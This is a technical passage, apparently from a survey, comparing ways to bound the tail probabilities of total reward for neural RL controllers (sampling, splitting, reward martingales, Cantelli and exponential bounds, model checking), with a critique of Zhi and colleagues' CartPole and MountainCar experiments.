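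The main danger is missing a way the controller can fail. Suppose the safer controller can also fail because of a gust of wind, which adds another 1 in 100,000 to the failure rate, and the proposal raises only the original failure rate. About 99% of the time, a batch of 1,000 episodes will then contain no gust failure. The estimate will be half the true value, and its sample variance will be misleadingly small. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns of this combination. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that, for any tolerance, a test based on the sample variance will probably report success by a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem. The largest possible weight is a better warning. Including gusts raises it from 0.000026 to about 2.9, and the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 episodes grows to 11 percentage points.

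Splitting avoids the weights by estimating the probability of failure in stages. As *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains, the probability of a rare failure is a product of larger conditional probabilities. In CartPole, the stages could end at pole angles of 4°, 8° and 12°. If the controller reaches each angle from the one before with probability 1%, the probability of failure is one in a million, but each stage only has to find events with a probability of 1 in 100. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to simulated driving. At each stage, the method discards the runs that came least close to a violation, copies the others, and simulates the copies again from an intermediate point.

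The copies made by splitting share part of their history, so they aren't independent and Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to them directly. The driving method converges to the right answer as the number of runs grows, which is weaker than a bound that holds for a given number of runs. Splitting also needs intermediate states that signal a coming failure, so it doesn't help with the failing controller, which goes straight from running to failed.

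### Return distributions learned in training

Distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole distribution of the future reward from each state, whereas a value function gives only the mean. Its Bellman equation requires the distribution at a state to match that of the next reward plus the discounted future reward from the next state. The network typically outputs either probabilities for a fixed list of total rewards or a list of quantiles, and we can use either to estimate P(R ≤ c).

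That figure is an estimate, and its error can go in either direction. Training reduces the average mismatch in the equation over the states that the controller visited, but it doesn't make the estimate consistently too high or too low, so the figure for the failing controller could as easily be 12% as 25%. The estimate can also miss rare events. A network with 50 evenly spaced quantiles has its lowest one at 1%, so a disaster with probability 1 in 1,000 can leave all 50 unchanged. Discounting also changes the quantity being estimated. With a discount factor of 0.99, the failing controller's discounted total is at most 50 in 74.7% of episodes, while its undiscounted total is at most 50 in 63.6%.

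The learned distribution is still useful for planning a test. It can suggest a threshold worth certifying, or identify states that are likely to lead to failure and should get more weight in a proposal distribution. If the tester fixes the threshold before running fresh episodes, the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid however inaccurate the network is.

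## Certified bounds compared with simulation on CartPole and the reachability benchmarks

Simulation can also check a proof. If a controller's average reward over many episodes lies far outside its certified bounds, there is an error in the theory or the software. Zhi and colleagues compared bounds with simulations on CartPole, MountainCar, B1 and B2, and concluded that their bounds "tightly enclose" the simulated results. They report both as curves, without a table of values, so readers can judge the gaps between them only from the plots and the accompanying description.

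### Controllers and noise levels

Zhi and colleagues trained the CartPole and MountainCar controllers as deep Q-networks. For B1 and B2 they used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions that trains one network to choose actions and another to score them.

| | CartPole | MountainCar | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training method | Deep Q-network | Deep Q-network | DDPG | DDPG |
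| Hidden layers × neurons | 3 × 200 | 2 × 200 | 2 × 100 | 2 × 300 |
| Activation function | ReLU | Sigmoid | ReLU | Tanh |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Uniform noise, radius | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For each system, they trained one controller on the continuous states and another on boxes. With two kinds of noise, this makes sixteen settings.

If the benchmarks use the standard coordinates, the noise is large. On CartPole, the uniform error in the angle can reach 0.2 radians, or 11.5°, so an upright pole can appear to be almost at the 12° limit. MountainCar's top speed in Gymnasium is 0.07, which is less than one standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Even at that speed, the observed velocity would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. The same noise levels would be milder in rescaled coordinates.

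### The comparison for mean rewards

Zhi and colleagues ran 200 episodes from each starting state. They plotted the average total reward with a shaded band of one standard deviation, and the certified upper and lower bounds on the mean. They report that the bounds enclosed the simulations in all sixteen settings and that their tightness varied with the system, the controller and the noise.

They also tested the MountainCar controller trained on boxes under uniform noise of radius 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1. The average reward fell as the noise grew, but the distance between the two bounds stayed about the same. They found no general link between the noise and the tightness of the bounds.

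The shaded band describes single episodes, so it is a poor guide to whether a bound on the mean is valid. For the failing controller, whose mean is 50, the band would run from about 0 to 100, while certified bounds of 45 and 55 would be correct and much tighter. The relevant scale for checking a bound on the mean is the standard error of the average, which is 3.5 for 200 episodes.

Even on that scale, a small error can go unnoticed. A lower bound of 52 on this controller's mean is false, yet about 28% of batches of 200 episodes average above 52 and would appear consistent with it. Simulation is better at catching large errors, such as a bound of 100. No simulation contradicted a bound in this way in the sixteen settings, which is evidence against a gross mistake in the bounds on the mean.

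Bounds that bracket the simulated means are weaker evidence that the verifier worked correctly. Training pushes the network towards satisfying the one-step condition on sampled noise, so a well-trained h may bracket the means even if the verifier never checked it. This matters on CartPole because, at the published grid width, the check as printed can't certify a mean above about 10 steps in Gymnasium's units.

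### The comparison for tails

Low totals can be rare from any one starting state, so Zhi and colleagues pooled the tail results across 200 starting states. They ran 200 episodes from each, or 40,000 per setting. For each state, they calculated bounds on P(R ≤ c) and P(R ≥ c) from their tail theorem, then averaged the bounds over the states and plotted the averages against the simulated frequencies.

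The paper describes the averaged bounds as tight, with an exponential trend upwards or downwards. It says the same holds for any single starting state, but shows no curves for single states.

An average of valid bounds is a valid bound for an episode that starts from one of the 200 states at random. But a valid average doesn't imply that every bound in it is valid. Suppose the bound is 10% for all 200 states, and the true probability is 5% for 190 of them and 100% for the other ten. The true probabilities would average 9.75%, so the averaged curve would look fine even though the certificate would be badly wrong for those ten states.

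Averaging causes a second problem because the lower-tail theorem applies only to thresholds below d, the certified lower bound on the mean, and d differs between starting states. At some thresholds, the theorem may cover only 150 of the 200 states. A safe average would use a bound of 100% for the other 50, but the paper doesn't explain how it treats them.

In their later work on barrier certificates, Zhi and colleagues ran far more simulations, with 10,000 episodes from each of 10,000 starting states, but again averaged the bounds over the states. For some systems, they certified that the controller avoids the unsafe region with probability 1, so a single simulated episode that entered it would have contradicted the certificate. They found no such episode in any system they had certified.

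A lack of failures in simulation did not guarantee that the ordinary method would find a certificate. For CartPole with uniform noise of radius 0.01, no simulated episode failed, but the ordinary method could not find a certificate. The weaker condition, which looks two steps ahead, did yield one.

### Targets taken from the simulations

The simulations also influence the certificates during training, through the penalty on bounds that lie more than 0.1 outside the range of simulated totals. To measure its effect, Zhi and colleagues trained certificates with and without this penalty in one setting for each system:

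| System | Controller trained on | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Boxes | Uniform, 0.2 |
| MountainCar | Continuous states | Gaussian, 0.08 |
| B1 | Continuous states | Gaussian, 0.3 |
| B2 | Boxes | Uniform, 0.1 |

The bounds were looser without the penalty in all four, as one would expect, since loose certificates also pass the checks.

The certificate remains sound when simulated rewards are used in this way. For example, a one-step episode that earns 100 with probability 99.9% and loses 99,900 otherwise has a mean reward of 0. About 82% of batches of 200 episodes contain no loss, and in those batches the training target for the lower bound is 99.9. If h is 0 at the end of the episode, a correct verifier rejects every starting value above 0, regardless of the target. The misleading sample can only waste training time or cause the search to fail.

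The penalty makes the comparison with simulation less independent, because training pulls the bounds towards the range of simulated totals. The tightness shown in the plots is therefore partly a result of the training target.

The target for d is also of little use for the lower tail. If d is just below the worst simulated total, the theorem covers only thresholds that no episode in that sample reached. The simulated frequency at those thresholds is zero, so any nonnegative curve lies at or above it. Testing the lower-tail bound on events that occur in the simulation requires a d well above the target. The paper does not list the values of d.

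For barrier certificates, Zhi and colleagues used a more demanding target, the observed frequency of safe episodes from each starting state. With this target, the lower bounds on the safety probability improved by 47.5% on average and the upper bounds by 31.7%. For rewards, the corresponding target would be the average simulated total rather than the best or worst. This might make the search harder, because a certificate needs room for slack, but the verifier would still protect against a bad target.

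### Which formula produced the tail curves

The published proof of the tail theorem leaves out the number of steps n, so it matters which formula Zhi and colleagues plotted. An example similar to CartPole shows how the candidate formulas differ. At each step, a controller earns a reward of 1 and makes a bad push with probability 0.1. The pole falls at the twentieth bad push, which takes 200 steps on average.

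Let h be 10 times the number of bad pushes left, and let Y be the reward so far plus h. Y rises by 1 after a good push and falls by 9 after a bad one. It is a martingale with d = 200 and steps of width w = 10. Every step earns 1, so we can set n = c and drop the termination term. The corrected bound is exp(−2(200 − c)²/(100c)).

The one-step formula, exp(−2(200 − c)²/w²), does not contain n. The published proof would use a width of 20 here, twice the largest change in h, but the last column uses 57.

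| Threshold c | Exact P(R ≤ c) | Corrected bound, w = 10 | One-step formula, w = 20 | One-step formula, w = 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20% | 13.5% | under 0.001% | 0.21% |
| 120 | 1.6% | 34.4% | under 0.001% | 1.9% |
| 150 | 11.3% | 71.7% | under 0.001% | 21.5% |
| 180 | 34.4% | 95.7% | 13.5% | 78.2% |

The corrected bound is valid but far from tight. With the published width, the one-step formula is below the true probability at all four thresholds, and a simulation would reveal the error immediately. With a width of 57, the same invalid formula gives a curve that lies above the exact one and follows it closely in the far tail. A worst-case estimate of the neural network's steepness could easily produce such a width. The overestimate happens to compensate for the missing n here, but it may not on another system.

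The corrected bound is loose for a general reason. A step of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so over a fixed number of steps the bound at z standard deviations below the mean is at least exp(−z²/2), even with an exact h. If the totals follow a bell curve, the comparison is:

| Distance of c below the mean | True probability | Smallest possible corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 60.7% |
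| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 13.5% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 1.1% |

In such a system, the corrected formula therefore can't produce a curve that stays within a few percentage points of the simulation at one standard deviation. Further out, both curves are close to zero and look almost the same on an ordinary axis. "Tightly enclose" could describe a close match at one standard deviation or one further out.

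The final form of the theorem, α + β·exp(−γc²), also probably did not produce the CartPole curves. It falls as c rises through positive values, whereas P(R ≤ c) can never fall. If the lower-tail curves for CartPole slope upwards, as the description of the trend suggests, they came from another expression, perhaps an earlier line of the proof. In MountainCar all totals are negative, so the final form slopes upwards there.

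The missing n matters less on short episodes. In *ReachNN*, the B2 controller reaches its goal in nine control periods. If the episodes with noise are about as long, leaving out n makes the exponent about nine times too large, compared with up to 500 times on CartPole. Agreement on B2 would therefore be weak evidence that the formula is safe on CartPole.

The paper doesn't link to released code, which would settle the question, or list the widths or the constants α, β and γ used for any curve. Zhi and colleagues also present the second set of B1 tail curves as results for Gaussian noise but label them r = 0.3, the notation for uniform noise. This is probably a misprint, since B1's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 elsewhere in the paper.

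Systems with known answers would be a better test than more CartPole simulations. If h is 0 after failure, a verifier for lower bounds should accept a starting value of 49 for the failing controller and reject 51. The tail software should bound the probability of a total of −20 or less in 100 fair tosses at 13.5%, not 10⁻⁸⁷. Both tests have exact answers, so a lucky choice of width couldn't make a wrong formula look correct.

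### Missing details

Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments needs the reward functions for B1 and B2, which the paper leaves out.

The certificate also leaves out CartPole's time limit. The paper lists four state variables for CartPole, so the state has no step counter, and h has the same value for a given state at step 5 as at step 499. The certificate therefore applies to episodes that run until the cart fails. If the simulated episodes stopped at a time limit, the certificate and the simulation describe different quantities.

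A step limit can greatly reduce the mean reward. A controller that fails with probability 0.002 per step has a mean reward of 500 without a limit, but only 316 with a limit of 500 steps. A lower bound of 400 on the mean is therefore valid without the limit but false with it. Upper bounds remain valid, because a limit can only reduce a sum of positive rewards. Lower-tail probabilities for thresholds below the limit don't change, because the limit doesn't affect episodes that fail before reaching it.

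### Larger systems and later work

Three of the four systems have only two state variables, although larger ones were available. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), by some of the same researchers, uses seven tasks with up to six variables, including B1, B2 and a car that follows another car. The paper trains four networks for each task and proves that, with each of the 28 networks, the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe region. The test suite in *POLAR-Express* (2023) adds spacecraft docking and quadrotors.

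Those proofs track the states reachable from a small starting set, while a reward martingale has to satisfy its condition across the whole state space. Zhi and colleagues attribute the longer times on CartPole to its extra state variables and name high-dimensional systems as future work.

There seems to be no published replication of Zhi and colleagues' reward experiments as of December 2026, and no later comparison on the same controllers. Later work on certificates has mostly concerned the probability of reaching a goal safely. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), for example, trains such certificates for continuous-time systems. Its training loss uses guaranteed bounds on the worst violation in each cell, whereas Zhi and colleagues use sampled states and noise.

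*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) checks certificates while the system runs and raises an alarm when the evidence contradicts them. Its tests on neural certificates cover 64 settings, with 50 planned runs of each, and include sensor disturbances and gusts acting on a pendulum. Reward martingales could be tested in a similar way, by drawing many sensor errors at each simulated state and comparing h with the average of the next reward plus the next h. This would test the one-step condition directly and show where it fails, whereas comparing total rewards can only show that something is wrong.

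For larger tasks, researchers still measure tails by simulation. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tests controllers on three simulated navigation tasks, where each episode accumulates a cost for unsafe behaviour and the mean cost should stay within a budget of 25. One training method, constrained policy optimization, met the budget with a mean cost of 19. But the worst 10% of its episodes averaged 139, so the other 90% averaged less than 6. With 100 episodes per training run, the tail figure for each run depends on only ten episodes.

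## Tighter bounds from variances, exponential moments and invariants

The corrected Azuma–Hoeffding bound uses only the width of each step, so for the failing controller it gives 88% where the true probability is 18.3%. Program analysis has sharper methods for the running time or total cost of programs that make random choices. These methods usually bound the probability that a cost is high. A cost is a reward with the opposite sign, so P(R ≤ c) is the probability that the total cost is at least −c, and the methods also apply to low rewards. Several of them assume that costs are never negative, which holds for MountainCar, where every step has a cost of 1, but not for CartPole, where every step has a reward of 1.

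### Higher moments

The mean of a total is its first raw moment, the mean of its square is its second, and so on. A tool can bound the second moment in much the same way as the mean. If the next step earns r and the rest of the episode earns R′, the square of the total is r² + 2rR′ + R′². Suppose that rewards are never negative and that u₁ is a nonnegative upper reward martingale. A nonnegative function u₂ then bounds the mean of R² from above if, at every non-terminal state,

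u₂(s) ≥ E[r² + 2r·u₁(s′) + u₂(s′)].

Because of the middle term, the tool has to bound the first and second moments together. For the failing controller, u₁ is 50 before failure and the condition becomes u₂ ≥ 1 + 2 × 0.98 × 50 + 0.98u₂. The smallest solution is 4,950, which is the exact second moment. Higher powers work the same way, and each adds one function and one inequality.

Markov's inequality turns these moments into tail bounds. A nonnegative cost with k-th moment m reaches t with probability at most m/tᵏ. In MountainCar, this bounds the chance of a slow episode directly. When rewards are positive, the method requires an upper bound on the total reward and treats the shortfall from that bound as a cost.

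With a limit of 500 steps, the failing controller's mean reward is still within 0.01 of 50, so its shortfall 500 − R averages about 450. Collecting at most 10 means a shortfall of at least 490, so the first moment bounds the probability of this by 450/490, or 91.8%. The second moment gives 85.4% and the third 80.1%. The bound falls to about 43% by the 42nd moment, but that would require 42 functions.

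### Variance and Cantelli's inequality

The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, and it usually gives a better tail bound than either alone. *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) presents a tool that bounds the variance automatically. Because the square of the mean is subtracted, an upper bound on the variance needs a lower bound on the mean, so the tool finds upper and lower bounds on every moment together. Having both also lets it handle rewards of mixed sign. If a step earns r = −1, the term 2rR′ is largest when the remaining reward R′ is smallest, so an upper bound on that term needs a lower bound on R′.

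If d is a lower bound on the mean and V an upper bound on the variance, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which the tool's designers call Cantelli's inequality, gives

P(R ≤ c) ≤ V/(V + (d − c)²) for every c below d.

One example is a random walk that starts at 0, moves by a random amount between −1 and 2 at each step, and stops on reaching d. The mean number of steps is between 2d and 2d + 4, and the second moment is at most 4d² + 22d + 28, so the variance is at most 22d + 28. For d = 100, the mean alone gives an upper bound of 51% on the chance of needing 400 steps or more. The second moment lowers this bound to 26.4%, and the variance lowers it to 5.5%. As d grows, the corresponding bounds for 4d steps or more tend to 1/2, 1/4 and 0.

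Wang, Hoffmann and Reps also compared their tool with an earlier one that bounds only raw moments. One benchmark draws coupons until it has all four kinds, which takes at most 44.7 program steps on average. The figures they list give 0.75% as the earlier tool's best bound on the chance of needing 200 steps or more. Using the fourth central moment, which is the mean fourth power of the distance from the mean, lowers this to 0.16%. On a random walk with a mean of 20 steps and a variance of up to 1,920, the two tools gave similar tail bounds. The bound on the standard deviation there is more than twice the mean, so subtracting the mean changes little.

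Their case study on a timing attack uses the lower tail. An attacker guesses a 32-bit password one bit at a time by averaging 10,000 running times of the password check for each bit. A guess goes wrong if an average falls too far below its mean or rises too far above it, and Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of each. The attack finds all but the last six bits with probability at least 83%.

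For the failing controller, the variance is 4,950 − 50² = 2,450, and the bound is

P(R ≤ 10) ≤ 2,450/(2,450 + 40²) ≈ 60.5%.

The mean and variance alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a controller that scores 10 in 60.5% of episodes and 111.25 in the rest has the same mean and variance and meets the bound exactly. The safer controller, which fails with probability one in a million per step, also has a standard deviation nearly equal to its mean, so its bound is about 50%, although the true probability is 0.001%.

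Bounding the variance by subtracting the squared mean from the second moment also magnifies small errors when both numbers are large. Suppose a controller has a mean reward of 450 and a standard deviation of 20. With exact moments, Cantelli's inequality gives P(R ≤ 400) ≤ 13.8%. If the upper bound on the second moment is 1% too high and the lower bound on the mean is 1% too low, the variance bound rises from 400 to about 6,460 and the tail bound rises to 75.7%. A neural certificate with slack at every grid point could easily have errors of that size.

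A lower reward martingale h avoids the subtraction. Let σ²(s) be the variance of r + h(s′) at state s. At each step, the reward collected so far plus h changes by a nonnegative average amount plus a random part with mean 0 and variance σ²(s). The random parts of different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the mean of the total σ² over the episode. To bound this variance, we can treat σ²(s) as a reward and find an upper reward martingale for it. The resulting bound can serve as V in Cantelli's inequality, under the same side conditions as the bound on the mean. For the failing controller, each step has a variance of 49 and an episode has 50 steps on average, which again gives 2,450.

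### Exponential moments

Powers of the reward treat only part of its distribution at a time, while an exponential combines all the moments in one function. Pick a number θ > 0 and look for a positive function g that is at least 1 at terminal states and satisfies

g(s) ≥ E[exp(−θr)·g(s′)]

at every non-terminal state. Multiply g at the current state by exp(−θ × the reward collected so far). By the one-step condition, this product is a supermartingale, and it is never negative. If episodes end with probability 1, its mean at the end of an episode is therefore at most its starting value, g(s₀). The final product is at least exp(−θR), so the mean of exp(−θR) is at most g(s₀). An episode collects c or less exactly when exp(−θR) is at least exp(−θc), and Markov's inequality gives

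P(R ≤ c) ≤ exp(θc)·g(s₀).

This proof needs no step width, no bound on the mean and no tail bound on the termination time. For the failing controller, let g be 1 after failure and G before it. The condition is G ≥ exp(−θ)(0.98G + 0.02), and its smallest solution gives these bounds:

| θ | G | Bound on P(R ≤ 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.666 | 73.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.281 | 46.3% |
| 0.085 | 0.184 | 43.0% |
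| 0.2 | 0.083 | 61.2% |

If g is exact for each θ, the logarithm of the bound is convex in θ, so it has a single minimum that a search can close in on from both sides. Every θ with a valid g gives a valid bound, so we can try any number of values and report the lowest result. Doing this with confidence bounds from samples would be a mistake. When rewards are negative, g may not exist for large θ. For example, if each step has reward −1 and ends the episode with probability 0.02, θ has to stay below 0.0202.

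The exponential method uses the probabilities of the possible steps, whereas Cantelli's inequality uses only the mean and variance of the total. The exponential method gives the same 43% bound as Hoeffding's sharper inequality because the controller's steps take only two values, which is the worst case for Hoeffding's inequality. The remaining looseness comes from replacing a yes-or-no event with an exponential curve. At θ = 0.085, for example, an episode that collects 20 still counts as 0.43 of a bad episode.

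The method does much better when failures are rare. For the safer controller, it bounds P(R ≤ 10) by 0.0026%, about 2.6 times the true value.

The variance can still give a tighter bound near the mean. The earlier controller, which makes a bad push with probability 0.1 at each step and drops the pole on the twentieth bad push, lasts 200 steps on average. Its total reward has a variance of 1,800.

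| Threshold c | Exact P(R ≤ c) | Cantelli | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| 120 | 1.6% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| 150 | 11.3% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| 180 | 34.4% | 81.8% | 88.7% |

Wang, Sun and colleagues developed exponential supermartingales to bound the running time T of program loops. Their algorithm finds a linear ranking function η, then searches for numbers α and β above 1 such that β·E[α^η(s′)] ≤ α^η(s), with β as large as possible. If η is never below K when the loop ends, then P(T ≥ n) ≤ α^(η(s₀) − K)·β^(−n). In the notation above, each step has a cost of 1, β is exp(θ), and g is α^(η − K).

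They report tighter bounds than Azuma's and Hoeffding's inequalities on every benchmark, but several of the listed figures seem to use the wrong exponent. One program is a walk on the whole numbers that moves down with probability 0.75 and up otherwise, and stops below 0. The figures imply that it starts at x = 5. With η = 2x and K = −2, the exponent should then be 12, but the figures match an exponent of 7, which would result from using x in place of η(x).

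With the correct exponent, the exponential bound on the probability of lasting 30 steps is 35%, not the listed 9%, so the older method's bound of 21% is tighter. At 110 steps, the exponential bound is tighter, at 3.6 in a million compared with 13 in a million for the older method. The largest β suits long running times. Choosing β for 30 steps lowers the exponential bound there from 35% to 19.7%, so the search for β is worth repeating for each threshold.

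### Leaving a well-behaved region

Bounds based on the mean fail when the mean is infinite. *Quantitative Bounds on Resource Usage of Probabilistic Programs* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A variable x starts at 0, and each pass through a loop adds a random number between −1 and 0.5. The loop stops when x falls below 0. Once x reaches 200, each pass also adds a random number between −1 and 2, so x drifts upwards and the loop may never stop. The mean number of passes is infinite, however unlikely x is to reach 200.

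Their method uses a stochastic invariant, which is a set of states together with an upper limit on the probability of ever leaving it. To prove the limit, the method finds a nonnegative function that never rises on average and is at least 1 outside the set. Its starting value is then an upper bound on the probability of leaving. In the example, the set is x < 200 and the function can be (x + 1)/201. The function starts at 1/201, so the program leaves the set with probability below 0.5%.

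The method then bounds the cost of a modified program that stops as soon as it leaves the set. Inside the set, x falls by 1/4 per pass on average and never ends below −1, so 4(x + 1) bounds the mean number of remaining passes. From x = 0 this is 4, and Markov's inequality bounds the chance of C or more passes by 4/C. A run of the original program with at least C passes either leaves the set or makes those passes inside it, so

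P(at least C passes) ≤ 0.5% + 4/C.

Chatterjee and colleagues print 1/C where the bound should be 4/C. Their theorem requires a nonnegative function, but their cost function, 4x + 1, can be as low as −3 when the loop ends. Adding 3 to the function fixes this and gives 4/C. Their software's bounds of 10% at 50 passes and 5% at 90 fit the corrected formula, which gives 8.5% and 4.9%.

The infinite mean does not affect the bound because it comes entirely from runs that leave the set. In the proof, all of these runs count as bad, so only their probability matters, not their length.

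The same reasoning applies to a MountainCar controller with no time limit. Suppose in at most 1% of episodes the car enters a region it may never leave, and it reaches either the flag or that region in at most 100 steps on average. The mean reward may be minus infinity, so no lower reward martingale can bound it, but P(R ≤ −2,000) is still at most 1% + 100/2,000 = 6%.

For rewards of either sign, let p bound the probability of leaving the region, and let M be a ceiling on the reward collected before the episode ends or leaves the region. If d is a lower bound on the mean of that reward, then

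P(R ≤ c) ≤ p + (M − d)/(M − c).

The second term uses the mean and the ceiling M to bound the probability of a low total. This bound is often loose because Markov's inequality must also hold when every total is either c or M. The region could express the event R ≤ c directly if it also depended on the reward collected so far.

Markov's inequality also loosens the bound on the chance of leaving the set. In the example with x, the function exp(3x) also does not increase on average inside the set, and using it lowers the bound on the chance of reaching 200 from 0.5% to less than 10⁻²⁶⁰. An exponential bound on the number of passes puts the chance of 90 or more below one in a million, while the software's bound is 5%. Chatterjee and colleagues use Markov's inequality because it applies to the widest class of programs. For narrower classes, they suggest higher moments or the Azuma and Hoeffding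 inequalities as future work.

Their software searches for the region and the cost function together, because a region chosen first might still have an infinite mean cost. It proved tail bounds for all 17 listed programs with infinite mean cost, mostly in under a minute. For one program, which models cryptocurrency mining where earlier rewards raise the chance of later ones, it proved that the total reward reaches 9,000 with probability at most 1%.

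### From polynomial programs to neural controllers

The proofs above do not depend on how the controller works, but the published tools do. Wang, Hoffmann and Reps write each moment bound as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and solve for them by linear programming. Their soundness check requires every assignment to change a variable by at most a fixed amount. Wang, Sun and colleagues handle loops that add constants and random numbers to their variables, where each random number has finitely many possible values. Chatterjee and colleagues allow unbounded changes, but the program's updates and conditions must be polynomial. None of these tools accepts a controller with hundreds of ReLU or sigmoid neurons.

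For neural controllers, the reward martingales of Zhi and colleagues bound the mean and, after the correction, give Azuma–Hoeffding tail bounds. Of the other methods, the exponential condition looks easiest to transfer. It needs only one network for each θ, and the verifier can reuse the method for averaging over sensor errors. The condition also multiplies g by a factor instead of adding a reward, so it suits the logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues. The network would then output the logarithm of g.

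The ceiling on CartPole remains even with the logarithm. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of log g. By the argument used for h, applied near the state where log g is lowest, the grid check can pass only if τ·L is at most θ. From a start 0.209 away from the nearest terminal state, log g can therefore fall by at most 0.209·θ/τ. At the published grid width of τ = 0.02, the bound exp(θc)·g(s₀) is at least 1 for every threshold above about 10 steps, whatever θ we choose. A useful proof for longer episodes would need a finer grid or separate bounds for each cell.

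Two recent papers supply parts of such a proof, though neither bounds a total reward. *Training with Hard Constraints* computes guaranteed bounds on each cell and shows that the certificate is valid if the loss on those bounds is zero. Conversely, if a network satisfies the conditions by a margin, its loss reaches zero once the cells are small enough. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* runs its tests on 16 existing pairs of neural controllers and certificates, and some of these certificates are logarithmic.

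*Beyond Expectation* comes closer from the training side. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with an exponential utility, which replaces the mean reward with

J = −(1/θ)·ln E[exp(−θR)]

when the aim is to avoid low totals. The exponential tail bound is then exp(−θ(J − c)), so training that raises J also lowers the bound. The paper proves that J is at most θ·D²/8 below the mean, where D is the range of possible totals. Together with a proven lower bound on the mean, this gives a tail bound, but a weak one when the range is wide. For the failing controller with a 500-step limit, it is about 98.7%. The paper also discounts later rewards, so its R differs from the plain sum.

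*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) bounds the whole distribution instead of a single moment. Its first method follows a loop for a fixed number of passes and then bounds the remaining probability. For the failing controller, 500 passes leave 0.004% of the probability unaccounted for, which is enough to prove a bound of 18.3% on P(R ≤ 10). Its second method bounds the remainder with an exponentially falling tail, where such a bound exists. The programs can use only non-negative integers and cannot sample from continuous distributions, so CartPole's state and Gaussian sensor noise would both have to be approximated.

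*The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (2026) bounds the moments of costs that come from combining smaller tasks. Its method allows retries and a fixed number of repetitions but no general loops, so it cannot represent an episode that runs until the pole falls. As of December 2026, no published work seems to bound the lower tail of a neural controller's total reward using variances, exponential moments or the cost-plus-invariant method.

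## Tracking the reward collected so far as part of the state

The best inequality in the last section gives an upper bound of 43% on the failing controller's chance of collecting at most 10, while the true value is 18.3%. Such inequalities lose precision because they use only a summary of the total reward, such as its variance or the mean of an exponential of it. We can avoid the summary by adding the reward collected so far, y, to the state. The extended system starts at (s₀, 0), and a step with reward r moves it from (s, y) to (s′, y + r). An episode collects at most c exactly when this system reaches a pair in which s is terminal and y is at most c. P(R ≤ c) is then the probability of reaching a fixed set of bad states, so any method that bounds such probabilities gives a tail bound.

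If rewards are never negative, we can stop tracking the total reward y once it exceeds the threshold c, because it cannot come back down. In MountainCar the total can only fall, so an episode counts as bad as soon as y reaches c.

### The exact recursion for finite models

For a model with finitely many states, it is convenient to track how much of the threshold is left. Let F(s, c) be the probability that an episode starting from s collects c or less. Splitting off the first step gives

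F(s, c) = Σ P(s′ | s) · F(s′, c − r),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and r is the reward for that move. At a terminal state, F is 1 if c is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. With nonnegative rewards, F is also 0 at every state when c is negative.

For the failing controller, the recursion is

F(running, c) = 0.02 · F(failed, c − 1) + 0.98 · F(running, c − 1).

A running controller always collects at least 1 more, so F(running, 0) = 0. From there each value follows from the one before:

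| c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(running, c) | 2.00% | 3.96% | 5.88% | 9.61% | 18.29% |

The last entry is exactly 1 − 0.98¹⁰. The controller that drops the pole on its twentieth bad push requires more computation, because its state is the number of bad pushes left. A threshold of 100 requires computing 20 × 100 = 2,000 values, which give the exact probability, 0.20%. The exponential method gave a bound of 1.2%, and the corrected Azuma–Hoeffding bound was 13.5%.

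The rewards can differ from step to step. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) describes an airport where 90% of passengers pass a standard check in 20 minutes. The other 10% spend 15 minutes in a first stage and 10 minutes in a final one. Between the two, they may need extra screenings of 5 minutes each, with probability 0.2 after the first stage and again after each extra screening. The target is for 99.999% of passengers to finish within 30 minutes. A passenger who has completed the first stage has 15 minutes left, enough for only one extra screening, and so finishes in time with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%. Overall, 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 99.6% of passengers finish in time. The paper gives 99.996%, which doesn't follow from these probabilities, but both figures are below the target.

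Probabilistic model checkers have long used this construction. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, explain that the traditional tools explicitly build the extended model, which can be n times as large as the original for a threshold of n and often exhausts the memory. They avoid this by working through the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on, keeping only the values needed for the next one. Moves with a reward of 0 stay at the same threshold, so each stage needs its own round of iteration. The method uses about as much memory as computing the mean, and it also produces the whole distribution up to n.

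Running time still grows with the threshold. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, studied whether it could instead grow only with the number of digits in the threshold. Even for models without loops, they proved the problem complete for PP, a class that includes all of NP, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely. For models with loops, they showed that polynomial memory is enough, and Haase and colleagues later placed the problem in a class that is probably smaller. These results matter for thresholds with many digits. A threshold of 500 on CartPole requires only 500 stages, and the main obstacle there is the continuous state.

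### Rewards that are not whole numbers

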